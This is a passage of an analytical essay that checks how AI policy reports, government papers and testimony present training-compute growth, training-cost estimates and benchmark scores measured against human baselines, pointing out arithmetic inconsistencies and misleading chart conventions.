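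The mistake probably did little harm. The annex's forecasts of British demand, which rise from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to as much as 13.6 in 2035, come from a model by the consultancy McKinsey. The model's sources include Epoch, chip shipment data, Nvidia's specifications and an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Epoch's data may have affected the forecasts, but the annex doesn't show how much.

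### Three editions of the international report

All three editions of the International AI Safety Report include a version of the chart, though the models, growth figures and caveats change.

The interim edition of May 2024 charts notable models and has the clearest warning about errors. It expected most estimates to be off by no more than a factor of two, and those for recent models with undisclosed details, such as GPT-4, by no more than a factor of five. Epoch adopted wider error ranges than these the following month.

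The January 2025 edition put growth at about 4x a year, or a doubling every six months. It compared this with the amount of compute a dollar buys, which had risen by only 1.35x a year, so spending must have grown about 3x a year. It reasonably concluded that the growth came mainly from investment in more chips rather than better chips.

The passage is less precise about which models it describes, applying the trend to "flagship models", the average model and notable systems. Growth of 4x a year for 13 years is a 67 million-fold increase, but the passage gives a ten billion-fold increase for 2010 to 2023. The two figures differ by a factor of 150, which is roughly the gap between a typical notable model and the largest.

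The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, charts the training compute of "leading AI models" from 2012 to 2025. The text puts compute growth at about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models. The caption credits Epoch and says that the largest training runs have "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP, but gives no error range.

The growth figure rises from 4x to 5x between the last two editions, but the sources don't show that growth accelerated. The 2026 edition cites an analysis by Sevilla and Roldán with "4-5x per Year" in its title, so the two editions could have taken their figures from opposite ends of the same range.

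| Publication | Trend as stated | Annual growth factor | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, Future of Compute review, March 2023 | 10 billion-fold in 10 years | 10x | Introduction |
| UK government, Bletchley paper, October 2023 | 55 million-fold in a decade | 5.9x | Text, with a chart of GPT models only |
| Interim edition, May 2024 | A billion-fold since Word2vec (2013) | about 6.5x | Text, with a chart of notable models |
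| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | 4x a year | 4x | Text and chart |
| UK government, Compute Roadmap, July 2025 | 10,000-fold by the end of the decade | about 5.4x if counted from publication | Text only |
| UK government, evidence annex, 2025 | Seven times faster than Moore's Law | 11.5x | Text and a note |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | 5x a year | 5x | Text, with a chart of leading models |

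### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

The 2026 edition has two incompatible figures for the growth of training compute by 2030. According to the "Key information" box at the start of the section on future capabilities, the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold. On the next page, Bengio and colleagues write that if growth of 5x a year continued until 2030, developers could train these models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today.

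Both numbers are powers of five:

**5^3 = 125**

**5^5 = 3,125**

The box therefore matches three years of growth at 5x a year, and the body matches five years. Counting from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030 gives five years. Three years from the report's publication would end in early 2029.

The box cites no source for its figure, though the body cites Epoch's trends page and the analysis by Sevilla and Roldán. At 4x to 5x a year, compute would grow 256-fold to 625-fold in four years and 1,024-fold to 3,125-fold in five, all well above 125.

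The box may be reporting a separate forecast in which growth slows. Growth of 125-fold in five years would need only 2.6x a year. The box does refer to "forecasts", and says this growth could happen without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Epoch's study of those limits gives some support to a lower figure. If today's largest run is 10^26 FLOP, 3,000-fold growth would bring it to 3 × 10^29, slightly above the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch judged feasible. Growth of 125-fold would bring it to only about 10^28, well below that limit.

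But the body of the report says that compute could continue growing "at current rates" without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy, and the current rate is 5x a year. An independent forecast would also be unlikely to equal exactly 5^3. Most likely, someone applied the 5x rate to the wrong number of years, perhaps in an earlier draft with different dates.

The choice between the figures would matter to a finance ministry. The 2026 edition puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million. If the compute a dollar buys keeps improving by 1.35x a year, it will improve about 4.5-fold in five years. A run with 125 times more compute would then cost about $14 billion, which a few of the largest companies could afford. A run with 3,000 times more would cost about $335 billion, in line with the Bletchley paper's warning about hundreds of billions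 of pounds. An official who saw only the larger figure might reasonably expect growth in training compute to slow before 2030 for lack of money.

The difference would also matter to anyone planning public computing. Britain's expanded AI Research Resource should be able to perform 420 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. At 40% utilisation, the whole system would need a little over two years for a training run 125 times larger than 10^26 FLOP, and about 57 years for one 3,000 times larger. A British government could imagine training a frontier model with several such systems if the lower figure were right, but if the higher one were right, it would have to use its computers for something else, such as testing other people's models.

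Hurried readers could also misread the box's efficiency figure. Immediately after the 125-fold figure, the box says that training methods should use compute two to six times more efficiently *each year*. Efficiency looks like the minor factor because its figure is an annual rate, while the 125-fold figure is a total for the whole period. Compounded over five years, the efficiency gain comes to between 32-fold and almost 7,800-fold, so it could easily matter more than 125-fold growth in compute. The 2–6x range comes from a study of past progress, and the body of the report notes that experts disagree about how long such gains can last.

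### How people read logarithmic charts

Such errors are difficult to spot on a chart with a logarithmic scale. The gap between 125 and 3,000 is a factor of 24, which takes up about a tenth of the height of an axis that covers 14 powers of ten.

Experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that many people struggle with these charts. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned American participants to see the same data on COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The groups also differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred.

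However, a Canadian experiment by Sevi and colleagues (2020), *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, found that people's support did not depend on which scale they saw. The findings are partly compatible, because people can misread a chart without changing their minds about a policy, especially one they hear about every day.

Officials may be better at reading charts than the general public, but experts can misread logarithmic ones too. Menge and colleagues (2018) tested members of the Ecological Society of America, many of whom use logarithmic charts in their work. On the main measure, 93% interpreted graphs correctly when the axes were linear and 56% when they were logarithmic. The logarithmic graphs used that scale on both axes, which makes them harder to read than a compute chart, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

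Linear charts don't suit training compute well, because nearly all the earlier points would lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic scale also makes it easier to see whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, because the line bends when the growth rate changes. The COVID-19 question tested a different skill, comparing amounts.

People also extrapolate exponential growth poorly from ordinary graphs or lists of numbers. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an exponentially growing series, and often about two-thirds gave answers below 10% of the correct value. Neither explaining exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved the results.

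None of these experiments used a chart of training compute, and most officials would have a briefing as well as the chart. Still, people are so poor at extrapolating by eye that officials will probably rely on whatever multiple is printed next to the line. A caption could give the growth factor, the years and models it covers, and the compute of the largest model at the starting date. An official could then calculate the 2030 figure and notice that 125 was wrong.

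## Training-cost estimates in EU guidance and congressional testimony

Legislators find dollars easier to judge than FLOP, so officials and witnesses often convert training compute into money. They divide a model's training compute by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour to get chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), then multiply by a price per chip-hour. Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of six, mainly because there is more than one way to price a chip-hour.

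### The price of a chip-hour

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, tried both of the usual ways. They worked at Epoch AI and Stanford, and the AI Index supported their study with a grant. The easier way is to look up what a cloud company would have charged to rent the same chips:

**cloud-rental cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour**

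The amortised method starts from the purchase price instead. Chips are still worth something after a training run, so the run should bear only the value they lose while it lasts:

**amortised cost ≈ chip-hours × value of a chip at the start × share of value lost per hour + energy**

Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, and Cottier and colleagues assumed their value falls by about 28% a year. Nvidia's A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Including the rest of the server multiplies that by about 1.66, and including the network between servers multiplies it by another 1.23, for a total of about $31,000 per chip. A year and a half later the equipment is worth about $19,000, and each further hour costs about 70 cents in lost value, plus a little for electricity.

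Few developers publish both their chip-hours and their costs, so the estimation methods can rarely be checked against true costs. One exception is BLOOM, an open language model that took 1.16 million A100-hours to train. The amortised estimate is $0.8 million (69 cents an hour) and the cloud-rental estimate is $1.99 million ($1.71 an hour). Judging by the project's grant and the final run's share of its energy use, the true cost was about $1.2 million. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, which is higher than both the cloud-rental estimate of $1.5 million and the amortised estimate of $0.7 million.

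Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised method for frontier models because the largest developers own their chips or rent them under private deals. That is reasonable, but the two small cases point in different directions and do little to confirm it. On average, the cloud-rental estimates are twice as high as the amortised ones.

The choice between amortised and cloud-rental cost matters much less for estimates of growth. For models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released, amortised cost has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x, and cloud-rental cost has grown 2.5x a year. If one method always gives a figure about twice as high as the other, both give the same growth rate.

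### GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in the AI Index

The widely quoted training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. Epoch's staff estimated them from cloud rental prices, as stated in the text beside the chart. People who quote the figures as what OpenAI and Google spent leave out the rental-price basis.

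The amortised estimates are $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, which reverses the order given by the cloud-rental method. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own chips, called TPUs, which it rents out but doesn't sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what a TPU costs Google. They used about $5,000, the average of an estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. The cloud-rental method uses the price Google charges its customers, which includes Google's profit.

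The cost labels on the AI Index chart are far too precise. GPT-4's is $78,352,034, although the chip-hours behind such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Cottier and colleagues give 90% ranges for amortised costs of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on ordinary AI chips and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. The resulting ranges for amortised cost are $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra.

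Both methods price only the final training run. They leave out failed runs, earlier experiments and the salaries of the people who did the work, as well as the purchase of data and the data-centre building. For four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of development as a whole. They assumed that all the computing together came to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run, and they found that research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29–49% of the total. For GPT-4, an official could quote any of these figures:

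| What the figure covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run, amortised hardware and energy | $40 million |
| Final run, cloud rental | $78 million |
| Hardware for the whole development, amortised | $90 million |
| Buying all the hardware for the final run | $800 million |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. This is consistent with the $90 million plus salaries, but also with a final run that cost somewhat more than either estimate.

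Newer evidence suggests that the omissions are larger than the 2024 study assumed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares companies' research budgets with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their budgets when they went public. Total spending was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. These multiples aren't fully comparable with the older range of 1.2 to 4, because a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models it never releases.

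The best figure depends on the question. The 2024 AI Index used its chart to argue that rising costs had effectively shut universities out of building leading models. The cloud-rental cost suits that argument because a university would probably have to rent its chips, though this figure still leaves out the cost of experiments. The amortised figure is the best estimate of what Gemini Ultra cost Google. For a government thinking of building its own training cluster, $800 million is more relevant than $40 million.

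### The Commission's "tens of millions of Euros"

The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk depends only on the number of operations used to train a model, whereas some American bills also set a condition in dollars. A company that has never counted its FLOP may still want to know roughly what it would have to spend to reach the Act's threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers about the law, included an estimate in the version online in March 2025. Citing Epoch, it said that training a model at 10^25 FLOP is "currently estimated to cost tens of millions of Euros".

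The link leads to *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), the summary of the cost study on Epoch's website. It gives no price for 10^25 FLOP, so someone must have calculated one. An easy way is to scale down the cost of a known model. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and half its cost is $20 million amortised or $39 million at cloud prices. Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a fifth of its cost is $38 million at cloud prices but only $6 million amortised. All of these figures except the $6 million support the Commission's sentence.

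GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and chips have improved since then. A price for 2025 should start from Nvidia's H100, which can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour:

**989 trillion × 40% × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour**

**10^25 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 7 million chip-hours**

**7 million × $2 ≈ $14 million**

Clark had already done this calculation in March 2024, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, and got $6.9 million, half as much. Clark used the same chip, utilisation and hourly rate but assumed that developers would train on 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's top speed. Clark then multiplied the result by 1.5 to allow for bugs and other mishaps, which brought it to $10.4 million.

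The assumption that chips run at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed now looks too optimistic, since the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 reached only about 17%. At DeepSeek's actual speed, a developer would need about 8 million chip-hours to reach the EU threshold, which would cost $16 million.

| Basis | Cost of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Clark: H100, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | $6.9 million |
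| Clark, with the margin for mishaps | $10.4 million |
| H100, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | $14 million |
| DeepSeek-V3's actual speed, $2 an hour | $16 million |
| Half of GPT-4's amortised cost | $20 million |
| Half of GPT-4's cloud-rental cost | $39 million |
| Denain and Wu's ranges: 15–35% utilisation, $1.50–3.00 an hour | $12–56 million |

The Commission's phrase is vague enough that most of this does not contradict it, though by 2025 an efficient developer's costs would have been near the bottom of the range that "tens of millions" suggests. A bigger weakness is that the sentence goes out of date, because the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while the price of a FLOP falls. At the rate of improvement Cottier and colleagues assumed, a run that cost $16 million at the end of 2024 would cost about $8.5 million two years later.

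Because the price was so low, Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it had anticipated. Clark reasoned that many companies, probably including the French developer Mistral, had already spent more than $10 million on a training run. (The rules also cover Clark's own company, Anthropic.) The figure for Mistral was a guess, and Clark didn't say how many companies the EU had expected to regulate. With DeepSeek's speed and Clark's own margin, reaching the threshold would cost $24 million rather than $10 million, and fewer companies would have spent that much. Still, Clark was surely right about the direction, because a fixed threshold gets cheaper to cross every year. Commission officials wrote that "a handful of companies" developed such models and added that this could change.

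Epoch's page appeared in June 2024, too late to influence the choice of threshold, but the cost estimate could have affected which companies thought the rules applied to them. A small developer that read "tens of millions" might reasonably have stopped worrying. If it mistook the figure for a whole development budget, it might have kept worrying longer than necessary, because the final training run may be only a small part of that budget.

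### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

In December 2024 DeepSeek published its own cost figure, which soon became much better known than any of Epoch's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks it down by stage of training:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
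| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes how it answers.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is a cloud-rental cost based on an assumed market rate of $2 per GPU-hour, even though DeepSeek writes of using its own cluster. The amortised method might well give a lower cost, perhaps by half if the average ratio from the 2024 study holds for DeepSeek. So $5.6 million is plausible for the final run, and there is no need to suspect that the company understated it.

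People who treat the figure as the cost of developing the model understate that cost, because the figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 models, which specialise in step-by-step reasoning, to teach V3 during post-training, and the table doesn't include the cost of developing that R1 model. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as they did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the $5.6 million would correspond to a computing budget of about $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek may have been more or less frugal than those companies, so this range gives only the rough scale of what is missing.

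### Tim Fist's testimony

On 8 April 2025, a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Fist (2025) argued in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* that DeepSeek's success was not a "Sputnik moment" for American AI. Fist works on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He commented on a draft of Epoch's 2024 cost study, which also cites him for the cost of networking equipment.

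Fist makes the cost argument in a long footnote, describing the $5.6 million as the "cost of computer chips", which a reader could easily take for the price of buying them. DeepSeek reported the cost of using its 2,048 chips for less than two months. As a purchase price, $5.6 million would come to about $2,700 per chip, when even the older A100 cost $15,000.

Fist then compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with similar benchmark scores that had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. He puts V3's cost at about a tenth of that of equivalent American models. The comparison rests on Epoch's database, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times the estimate for V3. On DeepSeek's type of chip, Fist calculates, Anthropic's run would have needed around 20,000 chips for three months, against 2,000 for V3. (V3 needed less than two months in reality,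 but the same slow speed on both sides leaves the ratio unchanged.)

To put the gap in context, Fist notes that developing a model of a given ability gets about four times cheaper every year, again citing Epoch. He concludes that V3 "wasn't too far off the overall cost-efficiency trend". His own numbers don't bear this out:

**4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5**

If training costs fall 4x a year, a model should be about 2.5 times cheaper to train after eight months. V3 was ten times cheaper after eight months, a rate of about 32x a year. At 4x a year, that fall would have taken 20 months, so V3 was about a year ahead of the trend.

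The mismatch is probably somewhat larger than that. For the 4x figure, Fist cites one Epoch analysis of better algorithms and another of better hardware, so the figure presumably combines the two. But he priced both models on the same chips, which removes any gain from hardware. If hardware contributes about 1.4x a year, algorithms contribute about 2.9x a year, or a factor of two over eight months. V3 would then have been five times cheaper than the trend predicts.

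Several uncertainties could close this gap. The largest is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute, because Anthropic doesn't publish the inputs needed to estimate it reliably. A threefold error would not be surprising, but the estimate would have to be five times too high to close the gap by itself. The rate of efficiency gains is also uncertain, but even 6x a year, the top of the range that Bengio and colleagues give, amounts to only 3.3x in eight months. The eight-month interval is itself approximate, because it depends on a report of when Anthropic finished training.

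In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual questions in English and slightly lower on software engineering. A fair comparison would therefore use a somewhat weaker and presumably cheaper American model. V3's cost figure also leaves out the costs of the teacher model, which makes V3 look cheaper to train.

Several modest errors together could put DeepSeek's V3 on the trend, though no single one is likely to. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet took half as much compute as Epoch estimated, the interval was twelve months, and algorithms improved by 5x a year, then V3 took a fifth as much compute as Sonnet, exactly as the trend predicts. Each assumption is plausible, but all three errors would have to be in the same direction. It seems more likely that DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend, perhaps by a factor of two or three, and that Fist's wording was too reassuring.

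Whether V3 was ahead of the trend or on it probably made little difference to what Fist asked Congress to do. He wanted to keep export controls on advanced chips, fund more research on AI reliability and set up a government team to analyse foreign models. He defended the controls by quoting DeepSeek's founder, who had said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips rather than money. That argument works in either case. If anything, the controls are less effective against a company that gets several times more out of each chip, and Fist might have had to answer that objection if he had said V3 was far ahead of the trend.

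The footnote's weakness strengthens Fist's case for a government team. He told the subcommittee that Washington's first reaction had relied on DeepSeek's analysis of itself. His own comparison had to rely on an outside estimate for an American model, although the model's developer could have given Congress the real number.

### The cost that "was not reported"

In a passage on distillation in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues also write that DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 for about $10,000, "though its pre-training costs were not reported". They cite the V3 technical report for this sentence.

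The statement is wrong. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the pre-training cost as $5.328 million, in the same table row as the $10,000 for post-training. DeepSeek put the table in the report's introduction and emphasised the low cost in the surrounding text.

Pre-training made up 96% of the reported cost and post-training 0.2%. Bengio and colleagues used the $10,000 figure to show how cheaply a developer can improve a model by distillation, and it is fair for that purpose, except that it omits the cost of the teacher model. But an official who reads that the larger cost is unknown cannot tell that it was more than 500 times as much, and might conclude that anyone with $10,000 can build a capable model. The developer must first have a pre-trained model. Many of these are free to download, so the concern about cheap copies still holds.

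### Costs in 2026

Cost estimates for the newest models are especially rough because developers are secretive. In a typical estimate, Bengio and colleagues say that acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart on a public data dashboard, tracks the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch's database up to July 2026. The highest amortised cost had risen roughly tenfold from GPT-4's $40 million, which would put it at about $400 million. That is growth of 2x a year, slower than the trends officials are likely to find. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by the start of 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites Epoch for growth of 2.4x a year since 2016 and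 3.5x since 2020. Starting from GPT-4's cost, growth of 2.4x a year would have reached about $740 million by July 2026, and 3.5x about $2.6 billion.

GPT-4 was exceptionally expensive for its time, which makes later growth look slow. Epoch also has no cost figure for most models, so the most expensive one may be missing from the chart. The slower rise therefore may not mean that developers have become thriftier. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives a projection of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, but it relies partly on a consultancy's forecast.

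Companies' total spending is easier to establish than the cost of any one model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $400 million training run would be about 4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for running models for customers, but a rival would also need to spend a good part of it on experiments before starting its own final training run.

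## Benchmark charts and the comparison with human performance

Benchmark charts show how well a model does on tests, while compute and cost charts show what developers put into it. Test scores alone mean little to most officials, so many charts add a line for human performance.

Versions of one such chart appear in the AI Index, on Our World in Data and in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition has an Epoch chart of scores on four hard tests.

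### Putting many tests on one scale

A score of 90% can be mediocre on one test and superb on another, so anyone who wants to plot a dozen tests together has to rescale them. The technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) does it by division:

**chart value = best model's score ÷ human score × 100%**

The chart covers 11 tests and sets human performance at 100%, so a value of 105% means that the year's best model scored 5% better than people did. The best models are above or close to the human line on most of the tests, but still below it on software engineering and operating a computer.

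Douwe Kiela and colleagues chose a different scale for a chart they published in 2021 and updated two years later in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*:

**chart value = (model's score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|**

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the test. Every test starts at −1, and 0 represents human performance. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses the same data and multiplies the scores by 100.

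The same result looks different on the two scales. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without a PhD-level background usually get wrong, even with internet access. The best model of 2025 scored 93%. The AI Index gives a human expert score of 81.2%, while the 2025 safety report gave 70%. The last row below uses GPT-4's 33% as the starting score.

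| How a score of 93% appears | Experts at 81.2% | Experts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points above experts | 12 | 23 |
| AI Index scale (human = 100%) | 115% | 133% |
| Our World in Data scale (human = 0) | +24 | +62 |

Dividing by the human score makes weak models look better than they are. GPT-4's score of 33% was only slightly better than guessing, but on the AI Index scale that is 41% of human performance.

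Both scales also end soon after the human line. A perfect score on GPQA Diamond would be 123% on the AI Index scale, and a perfect score on MMMU, a test that combines text with diagrams and tables, would be 113%. The lines rise steeply and then flatten just above 100% because the test has no questions left that the best models get wrong. A reader could easily conclude instead that AI levels off at about human ability.

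The AI Index shows how easily people can confuse a rescaled score with a raw one. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but later in the same chapter it reports that the best model as of February 2026 solves 76.8% of the tasks. The Decoder's news article *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) repeated the jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent" without mentioning a human baseline, so its readers would think that AI could solve almost every task.

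Both of the Index's figures can be right only if its human baseline is near 80%. Neither the chart nor its footnote gives the baseline. A baseline near 80% would be odd, because the tasks come from issues that programmers had already fixed, so those programmers scored 100% by definition.

### Who the humans were

The two expert scores for GPQA Diamond come from different people. The 81.2% is from the experts who checked the questions when the test was created. The Diamond set consists largely of questions that those experts got right and non-experts got wrong, which raises the experts' score. The 70% is from people with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited to take the test in 2024.

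OpenAI's o1-preview matched the lower expert baseline in September 2024 but was still 11 points below the higher one. Later that year, o3 became the first model to pass the higher baseline, with 87.7%. The choice of baseline shifted the date of expert-level performance by only about three months because scores were rising fast. On a test where progress is slower, the same choice could shift the date by years.

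The human baseline for MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, is much weaker. In May 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* described a score of 84.3% as close to that of "expert human testers". The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* put OpenAI's o1 at 94.8%, "matching" the expert testers. It added in brackets that this meant one gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although the interim report had referred to "testers" in the plural.

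"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reports the scores of six university students on 20 of the MATH problems, which they had an hour to solve without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%, or 18 out of 20. With so few problems, the medallist's expected score on the whole test could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The paper offers the scores as a rough comparison, and 20 problems can't support a more precise one. But when a chart shows a human score as a line, it looks as reliable as a model's score on thousands of problems.

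For MMMU, the AI Index uses the score of the *best* human expert, 88.6%, as the human baseline, so a model can fall below that line and still beat most of the experts who took the test. Time limits also affect the comparison. On LongBench v2, which asks questions about very long documents, human experts scored 53.7%, but they had 15 minutes. The best model's score of 57.7% is little evidence of how it would compare with an expert who had several hours.

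### What a score above the line shows

A model above the human line got more of a test's questions right than a particular group of people did under particular conditions. Our World in Data describes this accurately, saying that crossing zero, the human level, means the AI "scored more points than humans". But the chart's labels suggest more than this, because Our World in Data replaced the names of the tests with names of abilities. SQuAD, in which the model finds answers in short passages, became "Reading comprehension", and a set of tasks called BIG-Bench Hard became "Complex reasoning". The new names make the chart easier to read, since few people outside the field would know the original ones, but a legislator who sees "Reading comprehension" above the human line will naturally think of tasks like reading a bill.

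The AI Index labels SWE-bench Verified "Autonomous software engineering". The benchmark has 500 tasks, all in Python and from just 12 software projects. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains why the nonprofit's dashboard switched to that harder test, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

A solution can also pass the test without being good enough to use. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the 2026 safety report includes its chart of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR asked maintainers of three of the 12 projects whether they would accept code that models had written in Epoch's own runs of SWE-bench Verified, on 95 of the 500 issues. They would have rejected many of the solutions that passed, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) ("PRs" are proposed changes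 to the code). METR also had them judge the original human solutions as a control, because maintainers can be picky about anyone's code. Epoch's line for SWE-bench therefore shows how often a model's code passes automated tests, which is more often than a maintainer would accept it.

Small changes to a test can also affect scores. The 2025 safety report cites a study in which adding obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems cut the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5%. Newer models may do better, but a chart of scores on the original problems couldn't have shown this weakness.

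The selection of tests makes progress look more uniform than it is. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about an earlier edition, the Index's staff said they had left out some tests because scores had barely moved. The best image classifier, for example, had improved by only 0.1 percentage points in a year. This is sensible in a report on progress, but it leaves a chart full of steep lines. The 2026 chart doesn't include reading an analogue clock, although the chapter covers it. In March 2026 the best model read about half of the clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people.

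Some benchmark questions are wrong. Stanford HAI warns of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", with the highest rate for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. That warning may rest on a misreading. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of a method's 50 top-ranked items that were correctly identified. If so, researchers found faults in 21 of the 50 *most suspicious* questions in a test of more than a thousand, which would be a far smaller problem than faults in 42% of the whole test.

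The scores come from several sources, including the companies that built the models. Stanford HAI says it assumes company-reported results are accurate, but notes in the same chapter that independent testers have sometimes found lower scores.

### How the wording changes in official documents

The UK government's paper for the Bletchley summit plots scores on two broad tests against training compute, but none of its charts has a line showing human performance. The only claim in the caption is that the scores improve as compute rises. The paper adds that it is much harder to predict how models will do on specific real-world problems.

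The paper's wording is less careful on calculus, where it describes GPT-3.5 as having "scored below most humans" and GPT-4 as being around the median human level. Most humans can't do calculus, so the comparison was presumably with people who had studied it and chosen to take an exam in it.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* argues that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can match humans at. That is a good reason not to dwell on the human line in benchmark charts at all. A model that is worse than an expert at writing malicious software could still be dangerous if it were cheap and could run continuously. Better-than-human handwriting recognition, by contrast, may pose no threat.

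A line marking human performance first appeared in the interim safety report of 2024. The report stated that AI had reached or exceeded "average human-level performance on some benchmarks". The 2025 edition dropped the word "average" and changed "some benchmarks" to benchmarks "across a wide variety of domains". Both changes make the claim sound broader, though neither is plainly wrong, since the tests cover many domains and some of the human baselines are above average.

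The chart lost more of its qualifications when other people summarised it. According to the 2025 caption, models went from poor results to surpassing human subjects on *some recent benchmarks* within a short time. *Final report of the IPCC of AI* (2025), a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin for its clients, states that AI can now "achieve or better human performance within a matter of months". The firm left out the benchmarks, so the sentence seems to cover any human activity.

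Something similar had happened to the AI Index's chart a year earlier. In April 2024 the journal *Nature* reported on that year's edition under a headline saying that "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell repeated those words in the title of a newsletter, adding "Really?", and objected that the claim rested on particular benchmarks whose labels suggest general abilities.

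In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems perform "at or above the level of human experts on standardised evaluations". They are right to limit the claim to standardised evaluations, but they support it with Epoch's chart, whose caption names no human baseline. The chart shows scores from April 2023 to November 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, MATH, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. It is good evidence that scores rose quickly, but a reader needs separate human results to tell whether AI systems outscored experts. Those results are reasonably reliable for GPQA Diamond and very limited for MATH.

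Bengio and colleagues warn prominently about such tests. The key points at the start of their chapter on capabilities include an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. Many tests are outdated or narrow, they explain, and many models may have seen the questions during training, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can score well by remembering answers, and most developers don't track or disclose contamination. The interim report had already said that developers had accidentally trained some models on test solutions. An official who copied only the chart into a briefing would miss these limitations, which the full chapter explains reasonably well.

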